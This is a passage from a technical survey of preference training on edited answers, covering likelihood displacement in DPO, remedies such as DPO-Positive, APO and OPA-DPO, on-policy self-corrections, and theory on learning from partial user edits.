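in units of the step size. With $p$ at 0.9 and $q$ at 0.5, the token loses 0.08. In the same units, the corrected word gains 1 if the model initially found both words equally likely, so thirteen such tokens after the edit would outweigh the gain. The loss is close to zero if the token is almost certain in the chosen answer, or equally likely in both. The full stop at the end of the crust answer should therefore do little harm. The calculation also assumes that an update to a token in one answer carries over fully to the same position in the other, which probably exaggerates the effect in a real model.

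In every pair, the marker that ends the answer comes after the edit. When Lai and colleagues trained their model for therapeutic dialogues with plain DPO, it gave this marker a much lower probability at the end of reference answers. Its average answer grew from 9.5 tokens after SFT to 17.8 after DPO, and the rate of repeated four-token sequences rose from 1.0% to 4.1%. These results fit the argument about shared tokens, although many of their edits were large.

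### Entangled gradients

Yuan and colleagues also derived a more general condition, which applies to any pair of answers. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\|\nabla_w\|^2-\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle-\|\nabla_l\|^2\big)$$

Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability, which points in the direction of model change that raises it fastest. $\nabla_l$ is the same for the rejected answer, and $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size. The inner product $\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle$ is large when the two gradients are long and point the same way. The chosen answer becomes more likely only if this inner product is smaller than $\|\nabla_w\|^2$. Yuan and colleagues call this dependence of each answer on the other's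 gradient "gradient entanglement".

Suppose $\|\nabla_w\|^2$ is 4 and $\|\nabla_l\|^2$ is 9. If the inner product is 1, the chosen answer gains 3 units and the rejected one loses 8. If the inner product is 5, the chosen answer loses 1 and the rejected one loses 4, so the gap still widens by 3. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often had the longer gradient, which makes both answers fall, as in the second case. If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, both can rise, which is a problem when training is meant to stop a harmful answer.

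Researchers tested the effect of shared text by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gave the correct label, and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. When the answers were just "Positive." and "Negative.", the chosen answer became more likely. When both continued with the word "sentiment", it became less likely, and when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", its likelihood fell further. The gradients for the chosen and rejected answers pointed in opposing directions when the answers were one word long, but became more alike as the shared ending grew. Within a longer pair, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for some identical words were almost the same. The contrasting words therefore helped keep the chosen answer likely, while the identical words after them made it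 less likely.

The condition predicted these results poorly. In both runs with a shared ending, the inner product was small enough that the probability of the chosen answer should have risen, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their approximation, which holds for very small steps, was too loose. The experiment is stronger evidence that shared endings do harm than that the formula can predict when they will.

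### Displacement in one-word answers

Shared endings are not the only cause, because preference training can lower the preferred answer's probability even when the answers are one word long. Yuan and colleagues proved that this doesn't happen in a simplified model in which only the last layer learns, but Razin and colleagues found that it does happen in real models. They gave each model a statement, asked whether it agreed, and used DPO on that one prompt to make it prefer one single-token answer to another. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

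| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

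The displacement was harmless when the two answers had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, some of the probability shifted to answers that meant the opposite of the preferred one.

Razin and colleagues explain this by how a model chooses its next token. The model computes an internal vector from the text so far, called the hidden embedding, and compares it with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding along the difference between those two tokens' vectors. Much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning, cancels in that difference, so the remaining direction can favour "Yes". Yuan and colleagues' simplified model keeps the hidden embedding fixed, so this cannot happen in it. Replacing one metal with another may be closer to the "No" and "Never" case than to replacing "positive"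 with "negative", because the names of two metals are closely related.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a pair raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, but barely changed the probability of an independently written answer. If lowering the probability of a rejected answer also affects answers similar to it, it would lower the probability of a chosen answer that means nearly the same thing.

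### Measuring similarity inside the model

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected answer. The score has the same form as the entanglement condition, with embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

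Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, by each measure. They took 512 pairs from each of five points in each ranking and trained models on each group separately. In every model, the order of the groups by CHES score exactly matched their order by how much training lowered the probability of the chosen answers. That probability rose after training on the lowest-scoring pairs and fell most after training on the highest-scoring ones. Edit distance predicted almost nothing, and the chosen answers became more likely after training on nearly every group selected by it. The results were similar on AlpacaFarm.

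CHES is clearly the better predictor for ordinary preference data, but this test doesn't show whether the same is true for minimal edits. The answers in these datasets were written separately, so the comparison is weak evidence about Pal and colleagues' case, where two texts differ by a word. High scores also tended to go with rejected answers that were longer than the chosen ones, so the ranking partly reflected length. And CHES can't assess the edit in the crust example. Each hidden embedding depends only on the text before the token it predicts, so two answers that differ only in the last word have the same sum of embeddings. If we ignore the full stop, the score is zero whether the reviser replaces iron with aluminium or with calcium.

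Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can undo safety training. Two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each wrote two answers to every prompt in a set of such requests. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and refusals counted as better. If both answers were of the same type, a reward model picked the better one. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

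DPO on these pairs lowered the models' refusal rates when it should have raised them. On the training prompts, Gemma's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on test prompts. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also lowered refusal rates.

The model wrote the two answers in each of these pairs separately, but they were similar in meaning. An edit that only rewords a refusal would have the same problem, because both versions are refusals. An edit that turns a harmful answer into a refusal provides the contrast these pairs lacked, even if much of the text stays the same.

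### Protecting the chosen answer's probability

Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Using $g(y)$ again for the change in an answer's log-probability, Yuan and colleagues give the loss for one pair as

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,[g(y_w)-g(y_l)]-\lambda\max\big(0,\,-g(y_w)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the unintended result in the crust example has a loss of 0.82, which is higher than before training. The intended result still has a loss of 0.640, since aluminium became more likely and the penalty is zero.

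DPO-Positive's penalty applies to the probability of the whole answer, so gains in the probability of easy words can offset a fall for the word that matters. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in models that turn text into structured records, where a correct and an incorrect record may differ only in a label. They tested six models on records of clinical communication and measured accuracy on the main labels with F1, a score out of 100 that accounts for both missed and false labels. Four of the six models scored lower after DPO than after SFT, and DPO-Positive scored within 1.5 points of DPO on all six.

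Their method adds an SFT loss only for tokens of the chosen answer whose probability is below a threshold. In the crust example, a threshold of 0.5 would select aluminium and leave out words the model already gets right. All six models scored higher with this method than with SFT, by an average of 4.5 points. But the chosen records were the correct ones from the dataset, so some of this gain may come from extra supervised training on difficult labels.

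A simpler option is to add an SFT loss on the whole chosen answer. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on ranked summaries, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected summary, while four methods with an extra term for the chosen summary, including DPO-Positive, consistently raised its probability. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding an SFT loss prevented the drop in refusals. But according to the entanglement formulas, the added loss also makes it harder to lower the rejected answer's probability. When the chosen answer is a minimal edit of the rejected draft, most of the SFT loss is on words the two share, so it can make the draft more likely too.

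Other methods limit the rejected answer's influence. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) traces displacement to the logarithm in the loss, which is so steep near zero that pushing down an already unlikely answer can dominate training. With its bounded version of DPO, which prevents this, the chosen answer's probability rose. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the Kullback-Leibler penalty in DPO's underlying objective that avoid driving both probabilities to zero.

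### Anchored preference optimization

Raising the chosen answer's probability isn't always desirable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a dataset whose chosen answers score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers score 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 would get worse by imitating the chosen ones. In UltraFeedback, about 80% of the chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model the researchers were training.

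Their method, anchored preference optimization (APO), therefore has two main versions. With $r_w=\beta g(y_w)$ and $r_l=\beta g(y_l)$ as the implied rewards, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. It suits corrections that are better than what the model would write, such as an expert's edits of its drafts. APO-down is designed to lower both probabilities, the rejected answer's more than the chosen one's. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the chosen ones.

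DPO always pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength. APO-zero differs mainly in that its push on each answer weakens as that answer's reward moves away from zero, so once the rejected answer's reward has fallen far below zero, most of the remaining push goes to raising the chosen answer.

This makes displacement less likely but doesn't rule it out. At the start of training both rewards are zero, so APO-zero's first step is in the same direction as DPO's, and the gradients of similar answers are just as entangled. In the crust example, its loss is about −0.027 for both the intended and the unintended result. On held-out pairs, however, APO-zero produced the highest implied rewards of the three methods for both chosen and rejected answers. APO's main drawback is that developers have to know whether the corrections are better than the model's own answers.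 This can change as the model improves, and using the wrong version of APO can leave the model worse than before.

### Comparing fewer tokens

If the shared tokens after the edit cause the damage, leaving them out of the loss could help. Ren and colleagues' coding model did better when the loss covered only the changed tokens, as described earlier. Yuan and colleagues propose a version in which the model learns which tokens to compare, with a small penalty for each one it includes.

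They also propose dividing each answer's gradient by the gradient's own length before subtracting one from the other. To a first approximation, this always makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. In the earlier numerical example with an inner product of 5, the chosen answer would gain 0.33 units instead of losing 1. But the gain shrinks towards zero as the gradients become more alike, so the model would learn very slowly from nearly identical answers. The method also requires computing the two gradients separately.

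Leaving out the shared tokens completely can make training less effective. Lai and colleagues found that their weighted loss worked best when it doubled the weight of changed tokens and halved that of shared ones, which reduced the rate of repeated sequences to 0.3%. Results got worse as the weight on shared tokens approached zero, which they attribute to the model losing context that keeps it stable.

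In plain DPO, the tokens that two answers share before their first difference already cancel out. Removing them from the loss, as *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) does for reasoning paths with the same beginning, should therefore make no difference.

Besides Dutulescu and colleagues' gradient-based weights, described earlier, two methods from 2026 choose tokens without needing to match up the two texts:

- *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts how often each token appears in the first 4,000 training pairs and drops the most frequent ones from the loss. This is cheap, but a common word such as "not" can be the whole correction.
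- Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, ask the model to judge the two answers and give more weight to the tokens it attends to while comparing them. This takes two extra passes through the model for each pair, and it depends on the model noticing the fault.

### Filtering the pairs

Developers can also drop the pairs most likely to cause displacement. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more, so the method requires discarding at least 85% of the data.

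The researchers also trained on human-labelled answers from a range of other models. The chosen answers became more likely, and the refusal rate didn't drop. This resembles using gold rewrites, since the answers were written independently of the model's own. But the models that wrote the answers, the labels, and the mix of refusals and compliant answers all changed together, so the result doesn't show that independent writing caused the improvement.

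A less wasteful approach is to give doubtful pairs less influence. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024) train several reward models and aim to weaken the update when the models' scores for an answer differ. They tested this method only on GPT-2 Medium, and it requires reward models, which DPO was designed to avoid.

Filtering out similar pairs seems to conflict with Huang and Goyal's finding that models tend to train better on pairs that differ a lot in quality but little in text. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) agrees that models learn little from DPO when the chosen and rejected answers are nearly identical, but argues that once the answers differ enough, the quality of the chosen ones matters more than making the rejected ones worse. CHES also ignores the gap in quality, unlike Huang and Goyal's score.

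The pairs that Razin and colleagues' filter kept tended to have one refusal and one compliant answer, so they differed in the way that mattered. Minimal edits were still useful in Lai and colleagues' experiments. With plain DPO, 86.8% of answers were acceptable when GPT-4.1 was told to make minimal changes to create the pairs, and 84.1% when it was not, a difference of five dialogues out of 182. With their weighted loss, the difference was eight dialogues. A filter for edited data should therefore remove edits that only reword an answer and keep small edits that correct a serious fault. Neither edit distance nor CHES can make this distinction alone.

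## Corrections the model would be unlikely to write itself

DPO has trouble with nearly identical answers, and it can also have trouble with corrections that are very unlike anything the model would write. Researchers call text on-policy if the model being trained would plausibly write it, and off-policy if it wouldn't.

A gold rewrite tends to be off-policy throughout, because its author chooses their own wording, order and level of detail, while a minimal edit is off-policy mainly at the changed tokens. But an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one very unlikely token can make the whole corrected answer improbable. Suppose that after "silicon and" the model gives aluminium a probability of one in a million, instead of the 0.2 assumed earlier. If the other nine words have a probability of 0.9 each, the minimal edit has a probability of about 4 in 10 million.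 A seven-word gold rewrite would be about as improbable if each of its words had a probability of 0.12.

### The argument from the KL penalty

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that DPO can't learn from such corrections. They start from the penalty in DPO's underlying objective, which is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model:

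$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,g(y)$$

Here $g(y)$ is again the answer's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model.

Suppose the trained model gives an answer a fixed probability above zero. As the reference model's probability for that answer approaches zero, $g(y)$ and the penalty both grow without limit. The paper concludes that no model trained with this objective can learn the answer, however good the answer is.

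This holds in the limit, but a language model normally gives every token some probability, and the penalty grows only with the logarithm. If the correct word earns $\Delta$ more reward than every alternative, the best model for this objective multiplies the word's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that gives:

| Reference probability of the correct word | Best probability if $\Delta$ is 1 | $\Delta$ needed to reach 50% |
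|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.6% | 0.46 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.92 |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 1.38 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 2.76 |

In the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of 1.38 means a judge prefers the correction 80% of the time. The penalty for a one-in-a-million word is therefore large, but a strong enough preference for the correction can outweigh it.

A near-zero probability for the whole answer is also weak evidence that the text is off-policy. If a model writes a 100-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.7, the whole answer has a probability of about 3 in 10 quadrillion. Yang and colleagues define on-policy text by a threshold on the whole answer's probability, but their experiments use the average log-probability per token, which is a better measure.

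They add that the problem affects only DPO, because PPO trains the model on its own answers. But PPO's objective has the same penalty, and the model would almost never sample the improbable correction, so it would have little chance to learn it.

### A shrinking update

They also argue that DPO training can nearly stop while a very unlikely answer is still too improbable for the model to write. DPO multiplies each update by $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$, which is 0.5 at the start. The answer's log-probability can rise steeply in the first updates, which makes its implied reward $\hat r_w$ large and the multiplier small.

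How well this explanation works depends on the number of unlikely tokens. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the rejected answer's probability doesn't change. If the probability of "aluminium" rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the chosen answer's implied reward is $0.1\times\ln 1000$, or 0.69, and the multiplier is 0.33. Even if "aluminium" became certain, the multiplier would fall only to 0.20.

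Small gains add up over a gold rewrite of 200 words. If each word's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.126, the implied reward is $0.1\times200\times\ln 1.26$, or 4.6, and the gradient multiplier is 0.01. DPO would then have nearly stopped learning from the rewrite, even though the model would still almost never write it. So the argument is much stronger for long gold rewrites than for edits with one or two surprising words.

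### Fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues propose making the corrections likely before DPO begins. Their method, OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO), has four steps:

1. LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, writes answers to 4,800 prompts.
2. GPT-4V receives the image, the prompt, the draft and a reference answer. It scores each sentence and rewrites the faulty ones with as few changes as possible.
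3. The researchers fine-tune LLaVA on both the revised answers and the reference answers.
4. They run DPO from the fine-tuned model, which also serves as the new reference model. Both the revised answer and the reference answer count as better than the draft.

In one example, GPT-4V changed a potted plant in the draft to a vase with flowers and added a sentence about Christmas decorations that the draft had missed. Its feedback on that image also introduced hallucinations.

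Step 3 avoids the KL penalty for drifting from the original model because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no such penalty, and DPO then measures drift from the fine-tuned model. On 200 heavily revised answers, plain DPO barely changed the average log-probability of the corrected text. The 7B model's divergence from the original was 0.039 per token after plain DPO, 0.276 after SFT alone and 0.371 after both. But the learning rate was 20 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which may explain part of the difference.

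The next table shows the percentage of image descriptions that contained a hallucination. AMBER has 1,004 images and Object HalBench has 300.

| Training | AMBER, 7B | Object HalBench, 7B | AMBER, 13B | Object HalBench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 55.7 | 31.8 | 51.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 31.3 |
| DPO only | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| Both | 11.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 16.3 |

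DPO alone clearly reduced hallucinations, although the corrected text became hardly more likely. It presumably did so by making the drafts' errors less likely.

If fine-tuning makes the corrections learnable, DPO should lower the hallucination rate more after fine-tuning than without it. The 13B model fits this on AMBER, where DPO lowered the rate by 8.6 points after fine-tuning and by 4.3 without it. For the 7B model, the reductions were about the same, 11.6 points after fine-tuning and 12.1 without it. On Object HalBench, DPO lowered the rate by fewer points after fine-tuning, though there were also fewer hallucinations left to remove. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on the same corrections in two ways.

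The loss in step 4 has two further parts. One trains the model to assign a correct answer a higher probability when given the original image than when given a copy with 30% of its pixels masked. The other discourages likelihood displacement by penalising low implied rewards for the preferred answers. Without the masked-image part, 15.7% of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence, compared with 0.6% for the full method. Without the penalty, 6.7% did. The method also weights sentences by GPT-4V's scores to concentrate training on the errors, but the published weights are highest for sentences with no error. Removing these weights and a similar set for the masked-image part raised the 7B model's AMBER rate by only one point.

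The paper's abstract reports an additional reduction of 13.26% on AMBER compared with the previous best method, RLAIF-V, which used 16,000 examples. This figure is the 4.6-point gap between RLAIF-V's rate of 16.2% and OPA-DPO's 11.6%, divided by the original model's 34.7%. RLAIF-V, which learns only from the model's own answers, did better than OPA-DPO on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions about images. OPA-DPO also made the 7B model more cautious, reducing the share of objects in an image that it mentioned from 51.6% to 47.9%. In one example, the 13B model left out the phone a man was using.

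### Choosing among the model's own answers

Another option is to train on the model's own best answers instead of outside text. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, argue for this from the formula for DPO's optimal model. The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a weight, so if the weight is bounded, a probability that starts near zero stays near zero. But the weight can be very large. When $\beta$ is 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000.

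They also state that after off-policy training, a hallucinated word that was the most likely choice stays more likely than the correct alternatives. This result doesn't cover the word the model is trained on. In the crust example, iron could stay more likely than the American spelling "aluminum", even if training on "aluminium" made that spelling more likely than iron.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues is better evidence. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote five answers to each prompt, and a classifier with access to the reference answer judged whether each one contained a hallucination. The answer least likely to contain one became the chosen answer, and the answer most likely to contain one became the rejected answer. For comparison, they kept the rejected answers and replaced the chosen ones with reference answers, which are gold rewrites. Both versions followed an earlier round of training on reference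 answers. The table shows hallucination rates.

| Chosen answers | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 55.0% | 61% |
| After the first round | 48.7% | 50% |
| Reference answers in the second round | 24.3% | 48% |
| The model's own clean answers | 13.7% | 34% |
| The model's own answers, unfiltered | 19.0% | 65% |

The model's own clean answers worked much better than the reference answers. In the last row, the researchers also kept prompts where all five answers were hallucinated or all five were clean. This nearly doubled the data, but some chosen answers then contained hallucinations, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher than before any training. On-policy text therefore doesn't make up for errors in the chosen answer.

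Selection also requires at least one correct answer in five attempts, so the filter drops the prompts the model always gets wrong. Those are the prompts where a correction could teach the model the most.

### Corrections in the model's own words

A model can also rewrite its own answer after someone else has found the errors. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used object detectors and two larger vision models to check the objects, attributes and relationships in LLaVA-1.5's image descriptions. A label counted only when two checkers agreed. LLaVA then removed or replaced the errors and added missing details, and the checkers examined the result again. The researchers discarded an example if LLaVA's description still failed after three to five attempts, depending on the model's size.

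They compared 5,200 of these self-corrections with the same number of corrections by GPT-4V. On 500 images from Object HalBench, 51.4% of the 7B model's descriptions originally mentioned an object that wasn't there. DPO lowered this to 38.4% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.2% with self-corrections. On AMBER, the rate fell from 32.5% to 31.7% with GPT-4V's corrections and to 12.6% with self-corrections.

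Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution mismatch. In a sample of 200 drafts, GPT-4V's corrections had a much lower average log-probability per token than the drafts, while the self-corrections had about the same average as the drafts. But the two sets of corrections may also have differed in accuracy. The self-corrections had to pass the checkers, while GPT-4V's corrections apparently did not, and 29% of GPT-4V's own descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image.

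The average log-probability per token can also hide how unlikely the corrected word is. In a 200-token description, replacing a near-certain word with a one-in-a-million word lowers the average by only 0.07. When the model sees only the question about the Earth's crust and the answer up to "silicon and", it gives "aluminium" the same probability whoever wrote the correction. If the model writes the correction itself, the surrounding text is more likely and the pair differs less in style, but the new fact can be as improbable as before.

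The model's limits also affect the correction. If a checker reports only that iron is wrong, the model can pass the check by naming oxygen and silicon and leaving out the third element. The model may have left things out of its image descriptions in a similar way, despite the step that added details. The share of objects that the 7B model mentioned on AMBER fell from 50.5% to 40.8%, while OPA-DPO reached a similar hallucination rate with a much smaller drop. With 10,900 pairs, the share fell to 37.8%. The checkers' vocabulary also covered only 148 kinds of object, 38 attributes and 17 relationships.

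The 13B model got worse at other tasks. On MME, a general test of image understanding, its overall score fell from 1,528 to 1,364 and its score for reading text in images from 132.5 to 72.5. The 7B model's overall score rose from 1,456 to 1,491.

### Repetitive answers with a new ending

Some corrections keep the start of the draft and replace everything after the first fault. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, built about 756,000 of these from answers that had become stuck in a loop. A program found where the repetition began and kept the text up to the end of the first copy of the repeated passage. Llama-3.3-70B then wrote a new ending without seeing the removed text. The repaired answer was meant to be within 20% of the original length.

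These pairs combine features of an edit and a gold rewrite. The two responses in a pair share a beginning, which cancels in the DPO loss, and have no shared suffix after the change. But the new ending comes from a much larger model than Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, so it may be off-policy from its first word.

Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model on the repaired answers with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. They measured the probability it gave to repetitive test answers and the share of repeated three-character sequences in its own output. They also identified the internal directions most associated with repetition and measured their overlap with the original model's, where 1 means no change.

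| Training against repetition | Probability of repetitive answers | Repetition in output | Internal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

They also trained models to favour the repetitive answers. SFT then gave a repetition rate of 0.72, nearly double the 0.37 in the table, so imitation strongly affected what the model wrote. DPO gave 0.40, slightly less than when it was used to discourage repetition, so it had no consistent effect on the output.

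Adding DPO after SFT made the repetitive test answers much less likely, but the model's own output became more repetitive. The non-repetitive test answers also became less likely: their perplexity (a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model) rose from 3.52 to 3.87. This resembles likelihood displacement.

The paper concludes that SFT tends to rewrite the internal representation of a behaviour, while preference training mostly changes how the model uses the existing one. However, SFT against repetition ran for 600 steps, while DPO ran for 60 steps at a learning rate 20 times lower, so DPO would probably have changed the model less in any case. The researchers also didn't run their repetition detector on the new endings, so some of the repaired answers may still have been repetitive.

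## Learning from edits that fix only part of the problem

A user who edits a draft shows that they prefer the new version to the old one, but not that the new version is good, because they may have stopped before fixing everything. Suppose a model lists the most abundant elements in the Earth's crust, in order, as "silicon, oxygen and iron". Oxygen should come first, and aluminium should replace iron. A user who notices only the second fault and changes that one word makes a partial edit, which leaves the list better than before but still wrong. The saved text looks the same whether the user checked the first two elements or skipped them.

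### Why users leave text unchanged

Users may leave text alone because they approve of it, can live with it, or never read it closely. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Those who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". Leaving a draft alone was often reasonable, though. Other surgeons rated the answers based on drafts as more accurate and complete than those written from scratch.

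Doctors also miss errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and planted errors in four of the drafts, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited and that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address the errors properly. If both ranges describe individual errors, at least four physicians edited each faulty draft without properly fixing its error.

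A clinician's decision to use a draft is some evidence of the draft's quality. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found an average of 0.27 errors in drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in drafts that they discarded. A few subtle faults, such as failing to refer a patient for urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but the difference of 1.1 percentage points amounts to only one or two of the 132 used drafts.

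An edit may not improve the draft at all. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports that physicians often edited an AI system's notes, but independent evaluators found no significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits.

### What each use of an edit assumes

SFT treats all of the edited text as correct. In the example above, it would teach the model to name aluminium, but also to put silicon first. If the dataset includes drafts that nobody edited, SFT trains the model to imitate those too. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, that would be 110 of the 144 drafts.

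DPO assumes only that the edited version is better than the original. The words before the first change cancel out of its loss, so the model learns nothing from the example about the order of silicon and oxygen. An unedited draft paired with itself cancels completely, so it has no effect.

Penalizing a draft for the amount of editing it received means assuming that heavily edited drafts were bad. An unedited draft then counts as perfect, even if nobody read it. The penalty is 1 for the partial edit in the example but would be 3 for a full correction, so it understates how wrong the draft was.

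Imitating edits also assumes that the model had access to the information the user added. *Actionable Feedback* studied notes from 30,000 medical visits, drafted by an AI product and edited by clinicians. It estimates that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit with information that the model's input didn't support.

The researchers simulated such edits to hospital summaries and fine-tuned three models on the results. The models' summaries then covered more of what clinicians had written but also contained more unsupported statements. Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Undoing the unsupported edits before training largely prevented this, so a deliberately partial edit can be better training data than a complete one.

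### A theory of how users edit

Misra and colleagues describe users with an edit distribution, $q(y'\mid x,y)$, which is the probability that a user who asked $x$ and received the draft $y$ ends up with the text $y'$. If the user leaves the draft alone, $y'=y$. They define the best model, $\pi_\star$, by the same formula as DPO's optimal model, with $-c(x,y)$ as the reward, where $c(x,y)$ is the average edit distance between the draft $y$ and the text users end up with.

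The theory then makes two assumptions about users. The first is the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi_\star(y'\mid x)}{\pi_\star(y\mid x)}$$

If the best model writes one answer nine times as often as another, users must change the worse answer into the better one nine times as often as the reverse. Misra and colleagues use this relationship to derive the Bradley-Terry model that DPO relies on. The probability that $y'$ is the edited version and $y$ the draft is $\sigma\big((c(x,y)-c(x,y'))/\beta\big)$, although their printed formula leaves out $\beta$. This result justifies using DPO even though the two texts in each pair depend on each other.

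The second assumption is that whatever the draft, the user has at least some minimum chance, $\gamma_{\min}(x)$, of producing the single best answer.

Together these assumptions imply that editing brings a model's answers closer to the best model's. Let $q\circ\pi$ be the distribution of texts after users have edited the answers of a model $\pi$. Then

$$\|q\circ\pi-\pi_\star\|_{\text{TV}}\;\le\;(1-\gamma_{\min})\,\|\pi-\pi_\star\|_{\text{TV}}$$

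The total-variation distance, TV, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if no answer has positive probability in both. The result is called a contraction because each round of editing shrinks this distance. The proof starts from the balance equation, which implies that editing the best model's answers leaves their distribution unchanged, so the two models can be compared after both have been edited. Then, whatever the drafts were, users turn at least a share $\gamma_{\min}$ of them into the same best answer, so only the remaining share can still differ.

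Suppose there are only two possible answers. The best model gives the correct one 90% of the time and the current model 10%, so the gap between them is 0.8. If users fix a wrong answer 25% of the time, the balance equation requires that they change a correct answer to the wrong one 2.8% of the time. After editing, 32% of the answers are correct and the gap is 0.58. The contraction result guarantees a gap of at most $0.75\times0.8 = 0.6$.

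Developers could train the model to imitate the edited answers and then have users edit its new answers. With perfect imitation, the gap would be at most 0.45 after the second round and under 0.1 after the eighth. If users had only a 5% chance of reaching the best answer, it would take 41 rounds to guarantee a gap under 0.1.

Real users may not meet either assumption. Someone can delete a rambling paragraph in a second but would almost never type that paragraph into an answer that lacked it. The balance equation then requires the best model to almost never write the longer answer, even if readers would find it nearly as good. A user who fixes one fault at a time also never turns a draft with four faults into the best answer in one edit. This makes $\gamma_{\min}$ zero, so the result guarantees no improvement. In the paper's example of a user who fits the theory, the user jumps straight to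 the best answer with probability $\gamma_{\min}$ and otherwise picks any answer at random.

### Three bounds

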